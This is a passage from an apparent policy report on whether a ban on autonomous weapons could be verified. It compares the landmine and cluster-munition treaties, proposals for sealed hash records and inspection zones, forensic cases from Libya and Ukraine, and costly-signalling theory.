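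Nobody has the job of looking for violations of the laser protocol, however. A soldier who can aim a laser at an enemy's eyes can also usually shoot the enemy instead. Armies kept some similar devices, such as the "dazzlers" that soldiers use to blind approaching drivers for a moment. A dazzler may differ from a blinding laser mainly in its power and the range at which soldiers use it. A drone that becomes autonomous when its operator changes a setting poses a similar problem. The laser protocol has held despite this ambiguity, but few armies were tempted to exploit it.

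### Mines and cluster munitions

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 prohibits its members from using, developing, producing, stockpiling or transferring anti-personnel mines under any circumstances. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten. Each member reports every year on its stocks and minefields, and can ask another member to explain suspicious conduct. Members can also vote to send a fact-finding mission, but the treaty has no permanent inspection body.

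Armies use mines to slow infantry and to guard ground they lack the soldiers to watch, though commanders disagree about how useful mines are. The Mine Ban Treaty nevertheless led many states to give them up. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that 157 of the 162 members say they have no stocks, and that 94 have finished destroying theirs, more than 55 million mines in all. Finland, which has a long border with Russia, joined in 2012 and destroyed about a million.

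Greece missed its 2008 deadline for destroying its stockpiled mines under the Mine Ban Treaty, Ukraine missed its 2010 deadline, and both still have some left. The treaty relies on help and persuasion in such cases, and Human Rights Watch's *landmine stockpiles and their destruction* (2019) credits the treaty's compliance provisions and cooperation among its members with resolving many problems over stocks. Greece began sending mines to Croatia for destruction in 2024, but the transfers paused in 2025.

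Cluster munitions open in the air and scatter many small bomblets. Some bomblets fail to explode on landing, and these kill civilians later. A 2008 convention bans cluster munitions on much the same terms as mines, with annual reports and no inspectors. Nobody has documented a member using them after joining. But cluster munitions are very effective against troops and vehicles spread over a wide area, and the United States, Russia and China have not joined.

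Neither Russia nor Ukraine belongs to the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Russian forces used cluster munitions extensively in 2025 and into 2026, according to Mine Action Review's *Clearing CMR 2026 Ukraine* (2026), and the United States began supplying Ukraine with cluster shells in 2023. Lithuania left the convention in March 2025 because of the threat from Russia, as TRT World's *Poland, Baltics signal intent to withdraw from landmines treaty* reported. In September 2026 a review conference in Laos condemned any use by anyone, according to a Cambodian official quoted in Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Third Review Conference Condemns Cluster Munitions Use* (2026). The convention seems to restrain its members, but the stigma it attaches to cluster munitions has not stopped the armies that use them most.

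### What the Landmine Monitor can detect

With no inspectors to rely on, the International Campaign to Ban Landmines set up the Landmine Monitor in 1998 to check compliance itself. The Monitor now covers cluster munitions too. More than a dozen researchers, covering over 30 countries, contributed to the 2025 edition. They compare governments' annual reports with official statements, news stories, photographs and social media. They sometimes visit affected countries but do not report from war zones. The campaign describes the Monitor as neither a technical verification system nor a formal inspection regime.

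Evidence of a violation can be very good even without inspectors. In 2022, rockets carrying mines were fired into the area around Izium, a Ukrainian city then under Russian control. Human Rights Watch interviewed more than 100 people there after the Russians left, and later examined photographs of the spent rockets. The markings matched a Soviet model that carries only anti-personnel mines, 312 in each rocket. On one rocket, someone had written the Ukrainian word for "from" and a word that referred to an organisation in Kyiv. A UN commission also concluded that Ukrainian forces had probably used such mines in Izium. Ukraine promised to investigate, and in June 2024 it still maintained that it was complying with the mine ban treaty.

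Researchers also know which armies own which mines. A PMN-4 mine in a Ukrainian field is almost certainly Russian, because Ukraine never stockpiled that type.

They find it harder to establish when an army laid mines and how many it laid. Ukrainian soldiers have posted videos of drones dropping mines, but the Monitor could not confirm the exact locations. In July 2025, after mines injured several Thai soldiers near the Cambodian border, Thailand accused Cambodia of laying new ones and formally asked for an explanation under the treaty. Cambodia replied that the mines were old. A British specialist judged from pictures that they had been in the ground for a few months at most. By October, the treaty's procedure had produced little beyond correspondence through the UN. The Monitor's 2026 edition also reports that American forces may have scattered mines from the air in Iran that March. Common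 Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026) quotes the evidence for this, which is images that researchers matched to places on a map.

The Monitor is weakest at detecting secret stocks. If a member declared that it had no mines but kept some in a guarded depot, researchers would probably find out only through a leak or after soldiers had laid them.

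The method would work less well for autonomous weapons, because it depends on recognising the banned object. Two Russian mines, the MON-50 and the OZM-72, show the difficulty. Either is lawful if a soldier watches for the enemy and sets it off, but forbidden if the victim sets it off with a tripwire. An investigator can look for the wire or the fuze, but a drone may have no comparable part to look for. Volunteers could collect wreckage, sales brochures and soldiers' accounts. With these they could often show that a drone had killed someone, but seldom that no person had chosen the victim.

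### The states that left

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. They said security in the region had "fundamentally deteriorated" and their forces needed freedom to choose their weapons. Finland's prime minister followed on 1 April, saying the country faced no immediate military threat but wanted more ways to prepare for change. Less than six months earlier, Finland and its Nordic neighbours had reaffirmed the treaty and urged all states to join it.

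The mine ban treaty requires states to give six months' notice before withdrawing. The three Baltic states notified the UN on 27 June 2025 and left on 27 December. Finland gave notice on 10 July and left on 10 January 2026, and Poland gave notice on 20 August and left on 20 February. No state had left the treaty before these five. Poland plans to buy almost 15 million mines from its own manufacturers, and Finland plans to begin producing one million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026).

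Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a withdrawal does not take effect while the departing state is at war. On 18 July 2025 it told the UN that it was suspending the treaty until its war with Russia ended, citing Russia's extensive use of mines. It argued that the invasion was a fundamental change of circumstances, since Russia had promised in 1994 not to use force against it. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines answers that the treaty allows no suspension and that its drafters meant it to apply in wartime. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025) notes that several states have objected at the UN. Ukraine has since made and used new mines, including types that drones can drop.

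Supporters of bans reply that leaving openly is different from cheating in secret. The five states announced their withdrawals, and their neighbours had at least six months to react. Most members have stayed, and Human Rights Watch counts Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga as new ones. Tamar Gabelnick, who directs the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, told The National that the withdrawals and new use "do not define the treaty" and pointed out that Lebanon joined during a conflict.

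The reply answers one of the sceptics' fears well, that an honest state will be stuck with a promise its enemy ignores. Lithuania's parliamentary speaker, Saulius Skvernelis, complained that the enemy "is not bound by any conventions", and Lithuania was free to leave the treaty. The reply works badly for Ukraine, which announced that it was suspending the treaty but remains bound by it. Evidence from Izium also suggests that Ukraine had broken the rules three years before the announcement, while claiming to follow them.

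Notice of withdrawal is also less useful when the weapon is software. Finland destroyed its mines and will need years to replace them, so the ban had a lasting effect on what its army could do. A state leaving a treaty on autonomous weapons might only need to update drones it already owned, and its rivals could do the same during the six months' notice.

### Whether the bans held because the weapons were of little use

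The five records fit the explanation that bans hold when armies do not much want the weapon, which Watts and Crootof's research also supports. This is awkward for the case that bans themselves restrain states. The ban with the cleanest record covers a weapon nobody needed, and the states whose armies most valued cluster munitions did not join the convention banning them. Because states choose whether to join, good compliance among members may show only that the states already willing to comply joined.

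Whether a state stays in a ban depends on more than how useful its military considers the weapon. In January 2024, Latvia's armed forces advised against leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. Their commander said that far more efficient weapons were available and that minefields need constant watching. Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that the country could defend itself without leaving. Finland's forces had said in 2022 that mines were not a critical capability. All three governments left anyway, seemingly out of fear of Russia and perhaps to show resolve.

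The treaty may also have restrained some states outside it. Human Rights Watch reports that, of the 15 non-members that make mines or reserve the right to, only five appear to be actively producing or developing them. The United States, which never joined, stopped exporting mines in 1992, before the treaty existed, and promised in 2022 not to help others use them outside Korea. But it sent mines to Ukraine in November 2024. Stigma probably restrains governments when the temptation is moderate, but there is little evidence that it restrains them in a major war in which the weapon is useful.

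### Which precedent fits autonomous weapons

Campaigners would most like autonomous weapons to follow the precedent of blinding lasers, but the time for that is passing. The ICRC itself calls autonomous weapons "already a reality", and Blanchard writes that they cause casualties every day in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Blanchard adds that armies can afford to lose them if they are cheap enough. Few people ever claimed that blinding lasers would be nearly as useful.

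Autonomous weapons work most like mines, since a sensor triggers the attack and the person who placed the weapon may be far away. Their military value and politics are closer to those of cluster munitions, because armies at war want them and several major powers oppose a binding treaty. If the willing states went ahead alone, the most likely result would be a treaty that most members kept but the leading users did not join. Members near a dangerous neighbour might one day leave it.

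A narrower ban might restrain states better. The ICRC would prohibit only autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and would limit the types of target, area, duration and scale of use for the others. Stop Killer Robots also wants a ban on anti-personnel systems and complains that the Geneva talks have not dealt with it.

The mine treaty offers a model, because it bans mines designed to be triggered by people but allows those designed to be triggered by vehicles. A similar rule for autonomous weapons would let armies keep systems that attack tanks, radars and incoming missiles, so they would give up less than under a ban on all autonomous weapons. Violations would also be easier to investigate, because investigators could disregard attacks on targets such as an empty radar station. Video of a drone chasing a lone soldier across a field wouldn't prove that the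 drone chose its own target, but it would give investigators a reason to check.

Two difficulties remain. Much of the fighting in Ukraine is against small groups of infantry, so an army there would still give up something valuable. Also, a drone that must avoid people has to recognise them, so its maker would have a lawful reason to train it on pictures of soldiers and civilians, and the resulting program could be used just as well to attack people.

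## The case that human control over weapons can be checked

Sceptics and campaigners mostly agree that nobody can look at a drone and tell whether it will choose its own targets. A few researchers accept this and would instead ask a weapon's owner for sealed evidence that a person ordered a given attack, inspect only the parts of the weapon that release force, or examine the wreckage afterwards.

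### A sealed record of each attack

*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), by the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, is the oldest detailed plan. They wrote it for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an association of academics who want a ban. They point out that if a treaty outlawed every armed vehicle without a crew, inspectors could check compliance fairly easily, because such vehicles have no room for a crew. But if the treaty allowed remotely controlled weapons, they argue, proving that the weapons' software has no autonomous option would be "virtually impossible", and armed forces would find the attempt far too intrusive.

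The simpler option, banning armed drones altogether, is no longer feasible. In *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024) counted around 40 countries with armed drones and did not expect those countries to give them up soon.

Gubrud and Altmann propose requiring human control rather than prohibiting autonomous weapons. A person would have to decide on every attack, and the state would have to keep evidence that someone did. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, argued that this requirement might well be verifiable even if a ban on autonomous weapons was not.

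The evidence from the operator's console includes the video and sensor data on the operator's screen, a second video of the operator's hands on the controls, and the commands that the console received. It also includes codes that identify the operator and the commander accountable for the attack. Gubrud and Altmann suggest keeping these codes in physical keys, without which the weapon would not work. The state keeps the data leading up to and including the attack order as the record of that attack.

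To stop the state from altering the record later, a computer calculates a hash, a short string of characters derived from the whole file. In an example from *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a common hash function called SHA-256 turns the 39,808 words of the Book of Genesis into 64 characters. The same text always gives the same hash, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody can practically work out the text from the hash.

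A recorder on the console stores the hash and the time of the attack order. Gubrud and Altmann call this recorder a "glass box", because its hardware and software would be public and every party could check what it did. A second glass box on the weapon detects the shot or missile launch and stores the time and a hash of the weapon's own data. Just afterwards, it receives the console's hash over the radio link.

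An international treaty body would keep a register of all remotely operated weapons. Its inspectors would visit periodically to check the boxes and copy the hashes. Altmann's later version would also let a state gather the hashes on a national server, which the treaty body could download from without a visit. The body would ask for the records themselves only when someone questioned an attack, or in occasional random checks. Altmann would have it delay these requests until the information no longer mattered to the fighting, which might take months but probably not much more than a year.

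### An example with invented times

Suppose a crew flies a reusable drone armed with a missile. The times and codes below are invented, and each hash has four characters instead of the 64 in a real one.

| Time | Event | What the glass boxes store |
|---|---|---|
| 14:03:07 | The operator orders an attack on a truck | Console: the time, and 7F3A, the hash of the operator's record |
| 14:03:09 | The drone launches its missile | Drone: the time, and C81E, the hash of the drone's own data |
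| 14:03:10 | The console's code reaches the drone | Drone: 7F3A |

Three weeks later, inspectors copy the codes from both boxes. Seven months after the attack, another state alleges that the drone chose the truck by itself. The treaty body asks for the operator's record and calculates the hash of the file it receives. If the hash is 7F3A, the file is the one the console sealed on the day of the attack. If an official has since cut four seconds in which the operator looked away, the hash might be 19D0, and the state would have to explain the difference.

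The treaty body also compares the times of the order and the launch. The order came two seconds earlier, so it could have caused the launch. If the drone had launched at 14:03:05, the operator would have approved an attack that had already begun. The code 7F3A on the drone also shows that the drone was in contact with this console around the time of the launch.

Real hashes need to be much longer than four characters. Four characters with 16 possible values each allow only 16⁴ = 65,536 codes, so a forger could make tiny changes to a doctored video until one version gave 7F3A. With 64 characters there are 16⁶⁴ codes, or about 10⁷⁷, which makes trial and error impractical. Mittelsteadt notes that some officially endorsed hash functions have turned out to have flaws, so a treaty body would need a way to replace a weak one.

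### What a matching code leaves open

A match shows that nobody has altered the record since the console sealed it, and the time stamps show that a command preceded the shot. Both conclusions depend on the boxes being genuine, correctly installed and fitted with accurate clocks, so inspectors would still have to visit to check them.

A matching hash does not show that the operator exercised judgement, because the hash seals whatever the console recorded, even a tired operator pressing a button each time the software proposes a target. The Israeli operators who reportedly spent about twenty seconds on each proposed target in Gaza could have produced flawless records. The record would still be useful, because an investigator could see what the operator looked at and for how long. Under Gubrud and Altmann's demanding standard, the commander must have enough information to tell soldiers from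 civilians without relying on the machine's assessment, and must otherwise hold fire. Video can show that a clear picture was on the screen, but it can't show that anyone thought about it.

A match between a launch time and an order also doesn't show that the drone has no autonomous mode. It might attack on command one day and by itself the next. If the drone is registered and returns to base, the autonomous attack should leave a launch time with no matching order, which inspectors could find at their next visit. An unregistered drone would leave no record in the system, so the treaty body would learn of it only from outside evidence, perhaps wreckage.

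If a drone's wreckage had no glass box, that would be a breach in itself, whether a person or software had chosen the target. This is an advantage of the scheme, because investigators could see that the box was missing even if they could not detect a difference in the software. They would still have to show whose drone it was.

Unregistered drones also affect how the treaty body should pick attacks to check. Gubrud suggests some routine random checks. If inspectors drew these from the hashes on file, they would see only attacks for which the state had prepared evidence. They would learn more by starting with attacks that outsiders had observed and asking for the matching records. If one in a hundred of a state's drone attacks had no human order, n random checks would have a 1 − 0.99ⁿ chance of including at least one of them, or about 63% for 100 checks and 95% for 300. If the share were one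 in a thousand, 100 checks would have less than a 10% chance.

Even a good chance of detection may not satisfy Nitze's test, because the inquiry could come up to a year after the attack, when the state may already have gained the military benefit. Gubrud argues that rigorous checking of suspicious attacks should be enough to deter states from using autonomous weapons. It may deter a government that values its reputation, but is less likely to deter one that expects to win its war before the inquiry starts.

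### Cheap drones and broken radio links

The 2013 scheme suits the armed drones of its time, which were mostly large and reusable, but many of the drones used in Ukraine are small and destroy themselves when they attack. For these, Altmann proposes that the drone send its data to the console just before the strike, and that the console calculate and store both hashes.

But jamming often breaks the pilot's link to the drone in those last seconds, and guidance software is meant to steer the drone the rest of the way. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* summarises research by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, which found that this software raised the hit rate of small piloted drones from between 10 and 20% to between 70 and 80%. The console would hold a sealed record of the pilot marking a vehicle,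 but nothing would show whether the drone then hit that vehicle or another one that its software had picked. If jamming cut short thousands of lawful records a month, the treaty body could hardly treat a gap as a sign of cheating.

Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible compared with the cost of the weapons. That is probably true of an aircraft worth millions of dollars. But Ukraine made about two million drones in 2024, according to The Decoder, and one company there sells a guidance module for $50 to $100. If a sealed recorder cost $50, fitting one to every drone would have cost about $100 million that year, and the treaty body would have had to register two million objects, many of which would fly only once. A cheaper scheme might put recorders only on the consoles, which crews reuse, but it would lose the evidence recorded on the weapons.

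### Inspecting only the parts that release force

Mittelsteadt wants to inspect the weapon before it attacks. Mittelsteadt argues that a drone consists of many subsystems, such as sensors, navigation, communications and weapons release, and that a treaty on the use of force concerns only a few of them. This answers the usual objection that inspectors would have to read all of a drone's software, since a forbidden program could hide anywhere.

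States would agree on which subsystems to open to inspectors, and Mittelsteadt calls these "verification zones". The remaining subsystems, probably including the operating system, would be "quarantine zones". Inspectors could not look inside these zones and would have to assume they contained AI.

To check a drone, an inspector would trace where the weapons-release subsystem gets its instructions. If they can come from a quarantine zone, an AI program might be sending them, and the inspector cannot clear the drone. If they come only from open subsystems that lead back to a person, the drone passes. Engineers could separate the zones physically, with no wire between them. They could also install a "checkpoint", a short program that accepts instructions only from approved sources. A checkpoint might let navigation software pass on a target's coordinates but block any order to fire from the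 same software. Inspectors could then concentrate on the checkpoint, which might be simple enough to understand.

If it worked, this inspection would show whether a particular drone could attack without a person on the day of the visit, which the glass boxes cannot show. It fits weapons with a distinct moment of release, such as an aircraft that launches a missile. A drone that attacks by flying into its target has no such moment, because the software that steers it also carries out the attack. The nearest equivalent is perhaps the fuze, where a checkpoint could keep the explosive charge safe until a person sent a command to arm it. But if the pilot could send that command at launch, the drone could still find its own target, and if the pilot had to send it at the end of the flight, jamming might block it.

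Mittelsteadt also proposes a quicker check, in which inspectors look for chips made for AI. A weapons-release subsystem with no such chip, and no connection to one elsewhere, is probably not under AI control. Mittelsteadt cites a McKinsey forecast that specialised chips would make up 70% of the chips in AI systems within five years, but warns that ordinary processors can also run AI programs and might be enough for small drones.

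Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that use autonomous guidance, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. These systems use components such as the Raspberry Pi 4, a hobbyist computer with no dedicated AI chip, and a Chinese equivalent that costs about $100. The absence of an AI chip therefore would not prove that a weapon lacks autonomous functions. Finding one would not prove much either, because permitted functions may also need it.

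A drone could pass inspection and receive new software the next day, so Mittelsteadt suggests ways to detect changes. Inspectors could keep a hash of the approved code and compare it at the next visit, or fit a device that periodically sends them a fresh hash. They could also monitor the faint electromagnetic radiation that electronics give off while running a program. A sensor would record the drone's normal pattern and alert inspectors when it changed, without reading any code. Researchers funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, detected malicious software more than 99% of the time using a nearly identical method.

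Such measurements would be harder to take on a front line. Mittelsteadt mentions ageing circuits, power lines and jamming equipment as possible sources of error, as well as AI programs that alter themselves. More basically, neither hashes nor radiation can distinguish a forbidden change from a routine update. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes Russian developers revising their drones quickly in response to reports from the front. If inspectors had to approve every revision, either they or the army would soon give up. Mittelsteadt would let inspectors hash only the code in a verification zone, which should mean fewer alarms.

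Mittelsteadt acknowledges other limits. The parts of existing weapons may be too interconnected to divide into zones, so states would probably have to introduce the design gradually in new models. Checkpoints could slow a weapon down, and openness could make it easier to hack. A determined, well-funded state could probably deceive inspectors. Mittelsteadt presents the methods as possibilities for engineers to investigate.

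### Evidence from behaviour and wreckage

Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare at King's College London, sees less point in inspecting production, because a simple autonomous weapon takes only basic programming skills to build. In *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (2025), he proposes judging weapons by how they behave in combat and what investigators can recover afterwards. He draws on *Sherlock Drone*, an article he wrote with Marcel Plichta on drone forensics, which covers extracting data from captured drones and tracing their parts.

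If a weapon responds much faster than a person could, software probably made the decision. Hundreds of drones that adapt together to unexpected events are also unlikely to have a pilot each. Altmann similarly suggests checking whether a swarm splits into more groups than its owner could have operators for. Neither speed nor numbers are conclusive, because drones following routes that someone programmed before launch can also arrive in large numbers.

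Captured drones may contain flight logs, images and video. Kallenborn treats the lack of any means of receiving commands as strong evidence that a drone is autonomous, and the lack of an AI chip as strong evidence that it is not. The Raspberry Pi designs have weakened the second inference. Training, published doctrine and intercepted orders could also support a finding.

Military drones can destroy themselves or encrypt their data, as Kallenborn acknowledges, and investigators lack reference copies of their software, which they often have for commercial models. Film of an attack can also mislead. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last minute and hit a pile of debris, apparently because of a glitch. If the drone had hit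 a second vehicle instead, a viewer could not have told whether the guidance had failed or the software had chosen a new target.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In March 2021, a UN panel of experts (2021) that monitored the arms embargo on Libya reported that forces allied with the government in Tripoli had driven back Khalifa Haftar's troops the previous year with Turkish help. It said that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating soldiers. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter with an explosive charge. The panel added that these weapons had been programmed to attack without a data link to an operator.

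The panel's text supports a weaker claim than that of some news outlets, which presented this as possibly the first time an autonomous weapon had killed someone. The word "or" makes it unclear which weapons did the hunting, and the sentence about programming does not describe any particular attack. bne IntelliNews' *Turkey ‘possibly behind world’s first battlefield killing by autonomous combat drone’* (2021) pointed out that the panel did not explicitly determine whether a Kargu-2 had killed anyone. The annex on the weapon is an infographic, and a footnote at the end of the paragraph reads only "Confidential source". That footnote follows a sentence about jamming, though Aviation Week's *UN: Turkish Drones Attacked Libyan Forces In Autonomous Mode* treated it as the source for the Kargu-2 claim.

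Turkish officials rejected the account. Ozgur Guleryuz, who ran the manufacturer, STM, said that an operator presses a button, according to the EurAsian Times. Ismail Demir, the head of Turkey's defence industry agency, said that Turkish forces have a clear procedure for giving the final order, according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*. But Demir acknowledged that Turkish weapons can have such technology, according to Kallenborn, and STM's website described an autonomous mode in which the Kargu-2 uses AI to identify a target. These statements can all be true, because the drone may have had both an operator-controlled mode and an autonomous one. No published evidence shows which mode its operators used.

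The same panel documented arms shipments much more thoroughly. For the freighter *Bana*, its evidence was a gap of more than two and a half days in the ship's tracking signal, a fuel receipt from the port of Tripoli, photographs of artillery on board and the testimony of three crew members. The panel's job was to find violations of the embargo, and bringing the Kargu-2 into Libya was a violation whether or not a person chose its targets. The panel therefore had little need to establish how the drone worked.

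An investigator with a mandate would have looked for a Kargu-2 with its memory intact or for sealed records from its operators. The investigator would also have needed a definition of an autonomous weapon. *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, used the case to urge states to settle on one.

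### Autonomous drones in Ukraine

Investigators have had much more evidence to examine in Ukraine. In June 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence published its findings from taking apart a V2U, a new Russian attack drone. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) reports that the drone contained a Chinese minicomputer built around an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a processor module that engineers also use in robots. The agency concluded that the drone could search for and select targets by itself.

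This showed what the V2U might be able to do, but not how it had carried out any particular attack. Operators could also fly it manually through the Ukrainian mobile phone network, according to United24 Media's *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia's AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone*. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* added that the drone's abilities would depend on how well its developers had trained the software. The OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025) nevertheless relies on press reports to list as autonomous an attack that injured people at a market.

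The evidence later became stronger. McAuliffe reports in *Lethal algorithms* that V2Us from late 2025 had no external communications hardware, so they passed Kallenborn's test for autonomy. In 2026, CSIS concluded that Russia had "likely fielded" a fully autonomous weapon. CSIS based this on the missing hardware, the onboard computer and the drones' behaviour, which included flying in groups and using visual markings to coordinate.

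On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* relays the New York Times' account of the investigation. Ukrainian officers and drone specialists concluded that operators had sent the drone to the petrol station and that its software then picked the exact target, probably a propane tank. The drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded there instead.

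Ukrainian commanders first suspected autonomy because recovered drones had Nvidia modules but no communication antennas, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. The missing antennas did not prove autonomy, because a drone can also follow a pre-programmed route, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* explains. Investigators found better evidence in a module's memory. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that the data was unencrypted. It contained pictures of the terrain and code listing the kinds of object the system had learned to recognise and attack.

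Readable code is about the clearest evidence an investigator could get, but it is uncertain which drone this code came from. The Insider writes that experts found the modules in the wreckage of other Russian drones, while International Business Times mentions debris from this attack as well as others. The code may therefore show how this type of drone works without showing what this one did. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, quoted in Rzeczpospolita, said the attack would be the first documented case of its kind if the findings were confirmed. The investigators also worked for one side in the war. Nvidia identified its module from photographs, but that doesn't confirm anything about the software. Russia had no treaty to violate and left the code readable, whereas a state cheating on a ban would probably take more care to hide its code.

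Even with the facts settled, lawyers could argue about whether this was an autonomous attack. It falls between In den Bosch's two categories, which are specific targets and whole classes of objects. The operators chose one petrol station, and the software looked for a propane tank there. Russia could say that a person had selected the target and the software had only refined the aim. McAuliffe describes the drone as partially autonomous.

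Outsiders know about Ukraine's own drones largely from Ukrainian officials and analysts. Nick Brown of the defence publisher Janes, quoted in Teslova (2026), *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, says Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornet drones towards a rough area more than 100 miles away, and AI directs them onto Russian military targets as they find them. According to McAuliffe, Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, has said that Ukraine used a drone in Crimea that could select targets without contact with a pilot. McAuliffe is less sure about quadcopters near Bakhmut that others have called autonomous, because some reports describe them as pre-programmed.

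Specialists still disagree about how far autonomy has gone. The CSIS research that The Decoder summarised in April 2026 found no fully autonomous weapons on the Ukrainian battlefield, but CSIS's study of Russia concluded that the V2U was probably fully autonomous. The research summarised by The Decoder drew on interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers, so it may describe Ukraine's weapons better than Russia's. A ban would probably make such assessments harder, because officials and companies that now have reason to advertise autonomy would want to keep quiet about it.

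### Prototypes and trials

Altmann and Gubrud's scheme reached the UN Secretary-General's advisory board on disarmament in 2014. Ten years later, Altmann wrote that it still needed development and testing, rules for weapons that destroy themselves, and a systematic study of how states might cheat. Nobody appears to have published a trial of a working glass box since then. The technology is familiar, since armed forces already record their remotely controlled attacks and hashing software is widely used. Altmann considers a lack of political will the main obstacle.

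Mittelsteadt's zones and checkpoints are also proposals. The study describes the hashing device and the radiation sensor as theoretical, and the DARPA-funded experiment tested the detection of malicious software, not compliance with a treaty. Only forensics is in regular use. Ukrainian intelligence uses it, as does Conflict Armament Research, which traces the parts of recovered weapons. No treaty yet gives neutral investigators the right to examine autonomous weapons from both sides of a war.

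States could test the recorders without waiting for a treaty. Altmann suggests using them as a confidence-building measure, with a trusted intermediary to hold the hashes and confirm that a recording is authentic. For hardware tests, Altmann points to earlier joint work on nuclear verification, such as the UK–Norway Initiative, in which the two countries practised inspecting the dismantlement of a mock warhead. Two friendly armies could similarly fit recorders to a few dozen training drones and jam some of the radio links. One army would then try to pass off an autonomous attack as a human decision, and the other would try to detect the deception from the records.

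## Whether a state can show what it intends

Recorders and wreckage can show how a state has used a weapon, and an inspector might establish what one drone could do on the day of a visit. But in peacetime, a rival wants to know whether an army plans to switch its drones to autonomous attack once a war begins.

Older military hardware revealed a good deal about a state's plans. A country without long-range bombers could not soon bomb distant cities, whatever its leaders wanted. Drones that can either wait for a pilot's confirmation or attack without it don't reveal plans in this way. A state that meant to keep a ban might own as many of them as a state that meant to break it, and the two would differ only in their orders, training and plans.

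### The documents that would reveal a plan

To prove its good faith, a government would have to disclose several kinds of document, most of which armed forces keep at least partly secret.

| Document | What it could reveal | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrine (guidance on how forces fight) | Whether units expect to fight on without operators when radio links fail | An army can publish one version and train from another |
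| Rules of engagement (orders on when troops may use force) | Who approves an attack, and whether they may approve a whole class of targets in advance | Commanders can rewrite them overnight |
| Procurement plans | Whether the army is buying enough control consoles for its drones | Contracts for lawful and forbidden versions may look the same |
| Legal reviews of weapons | Which functions government lawyers examined and approved | The lawyers may have seen only the piloted mode |
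| Budgets | How much goes to training operators and how much to autonomy | Broad headings and secret accounts hide the details |
| Test plans | Whether engineers are trying out attacks without confirmation | The same trial may serve a permitted function, such as following a marked vehicle |

The documents would be most useful when read together. If an army's plans call for launching 5,000 drones in one night but its budget pays for only 200 pilots, the army probably doesn't intend to have a person steer each drone.

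A state could also disclose these documents in full and still leave its rival unsure what its forces would do, because the wording can be unclear. The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares allies' wording. The United States requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", British policy refers to "appropriate human oversight", and NATO's principles refer to judgement and care. Even one army's terms can be unclear. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, imagines a brigade that launches a drone swarm against a particular formation of enemy tanks, which aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. The tanks scatter before the swarm arrives, and American policy doesn't settle whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation.

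### Cheap talk and costly signals

Game theorists call a statement that costs nothing to make "cheap talk". Suppose a government thinks its rival is equally likely to be honest or to be a cheat. An honest rival would certainly declare that it will keep the ban. If a cheat would certainly declare this too, the declaration changes nothing, and the chance that the rival is honest remains 50%. If lying were expensive enough that only one cheat in four would do it, the chance would rise to

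0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 0.8.

A state's declaration of its intentions is informative when a state with other intentions would usually not have made it. The same words can therefore be informative in one case and not in another.

A costly signal is a statement or action that harms the sender enough to deter a less committed sender from using it. Game Theory 101's *How can highly resolved actors convince others about how much they care*, a short lesson on a teaching website, explains the usual version. A government can prove that it cares a lot about a dispute by imposing sanctions that also hurt its own economy, because a government that cared less would not think the sanctions worth the loss.

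Proving restraint is harder than proving resolve, because a cheat may value its rival's trust more than an honest state does. To use invented numbers, suppose trust is worth 10 to an honest state, which can spend less on defence, and 20 to a cheat, which can also prepare undisturbed. A flat fee of 12 would deter the honest state but not the cheat, so money alone is a poor test of peaceful intentions. A good signal has to harm a cheat more than an honest state. An honest state that opened its test ranges to foreign visitors might lose 4 through inconvenience and the exposure of minor secrets, leaving it 6 ahead. A cheat might lose 25, because the visitors could discover the forbidden work, leaving it 5 worse off.

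### Four ways to make a promise expensive

In 2023, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied these ideas to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They used four types of signal that the political scientist Kai Quek set out in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*. The types differ in when the sender pays and whether it can recover the money.

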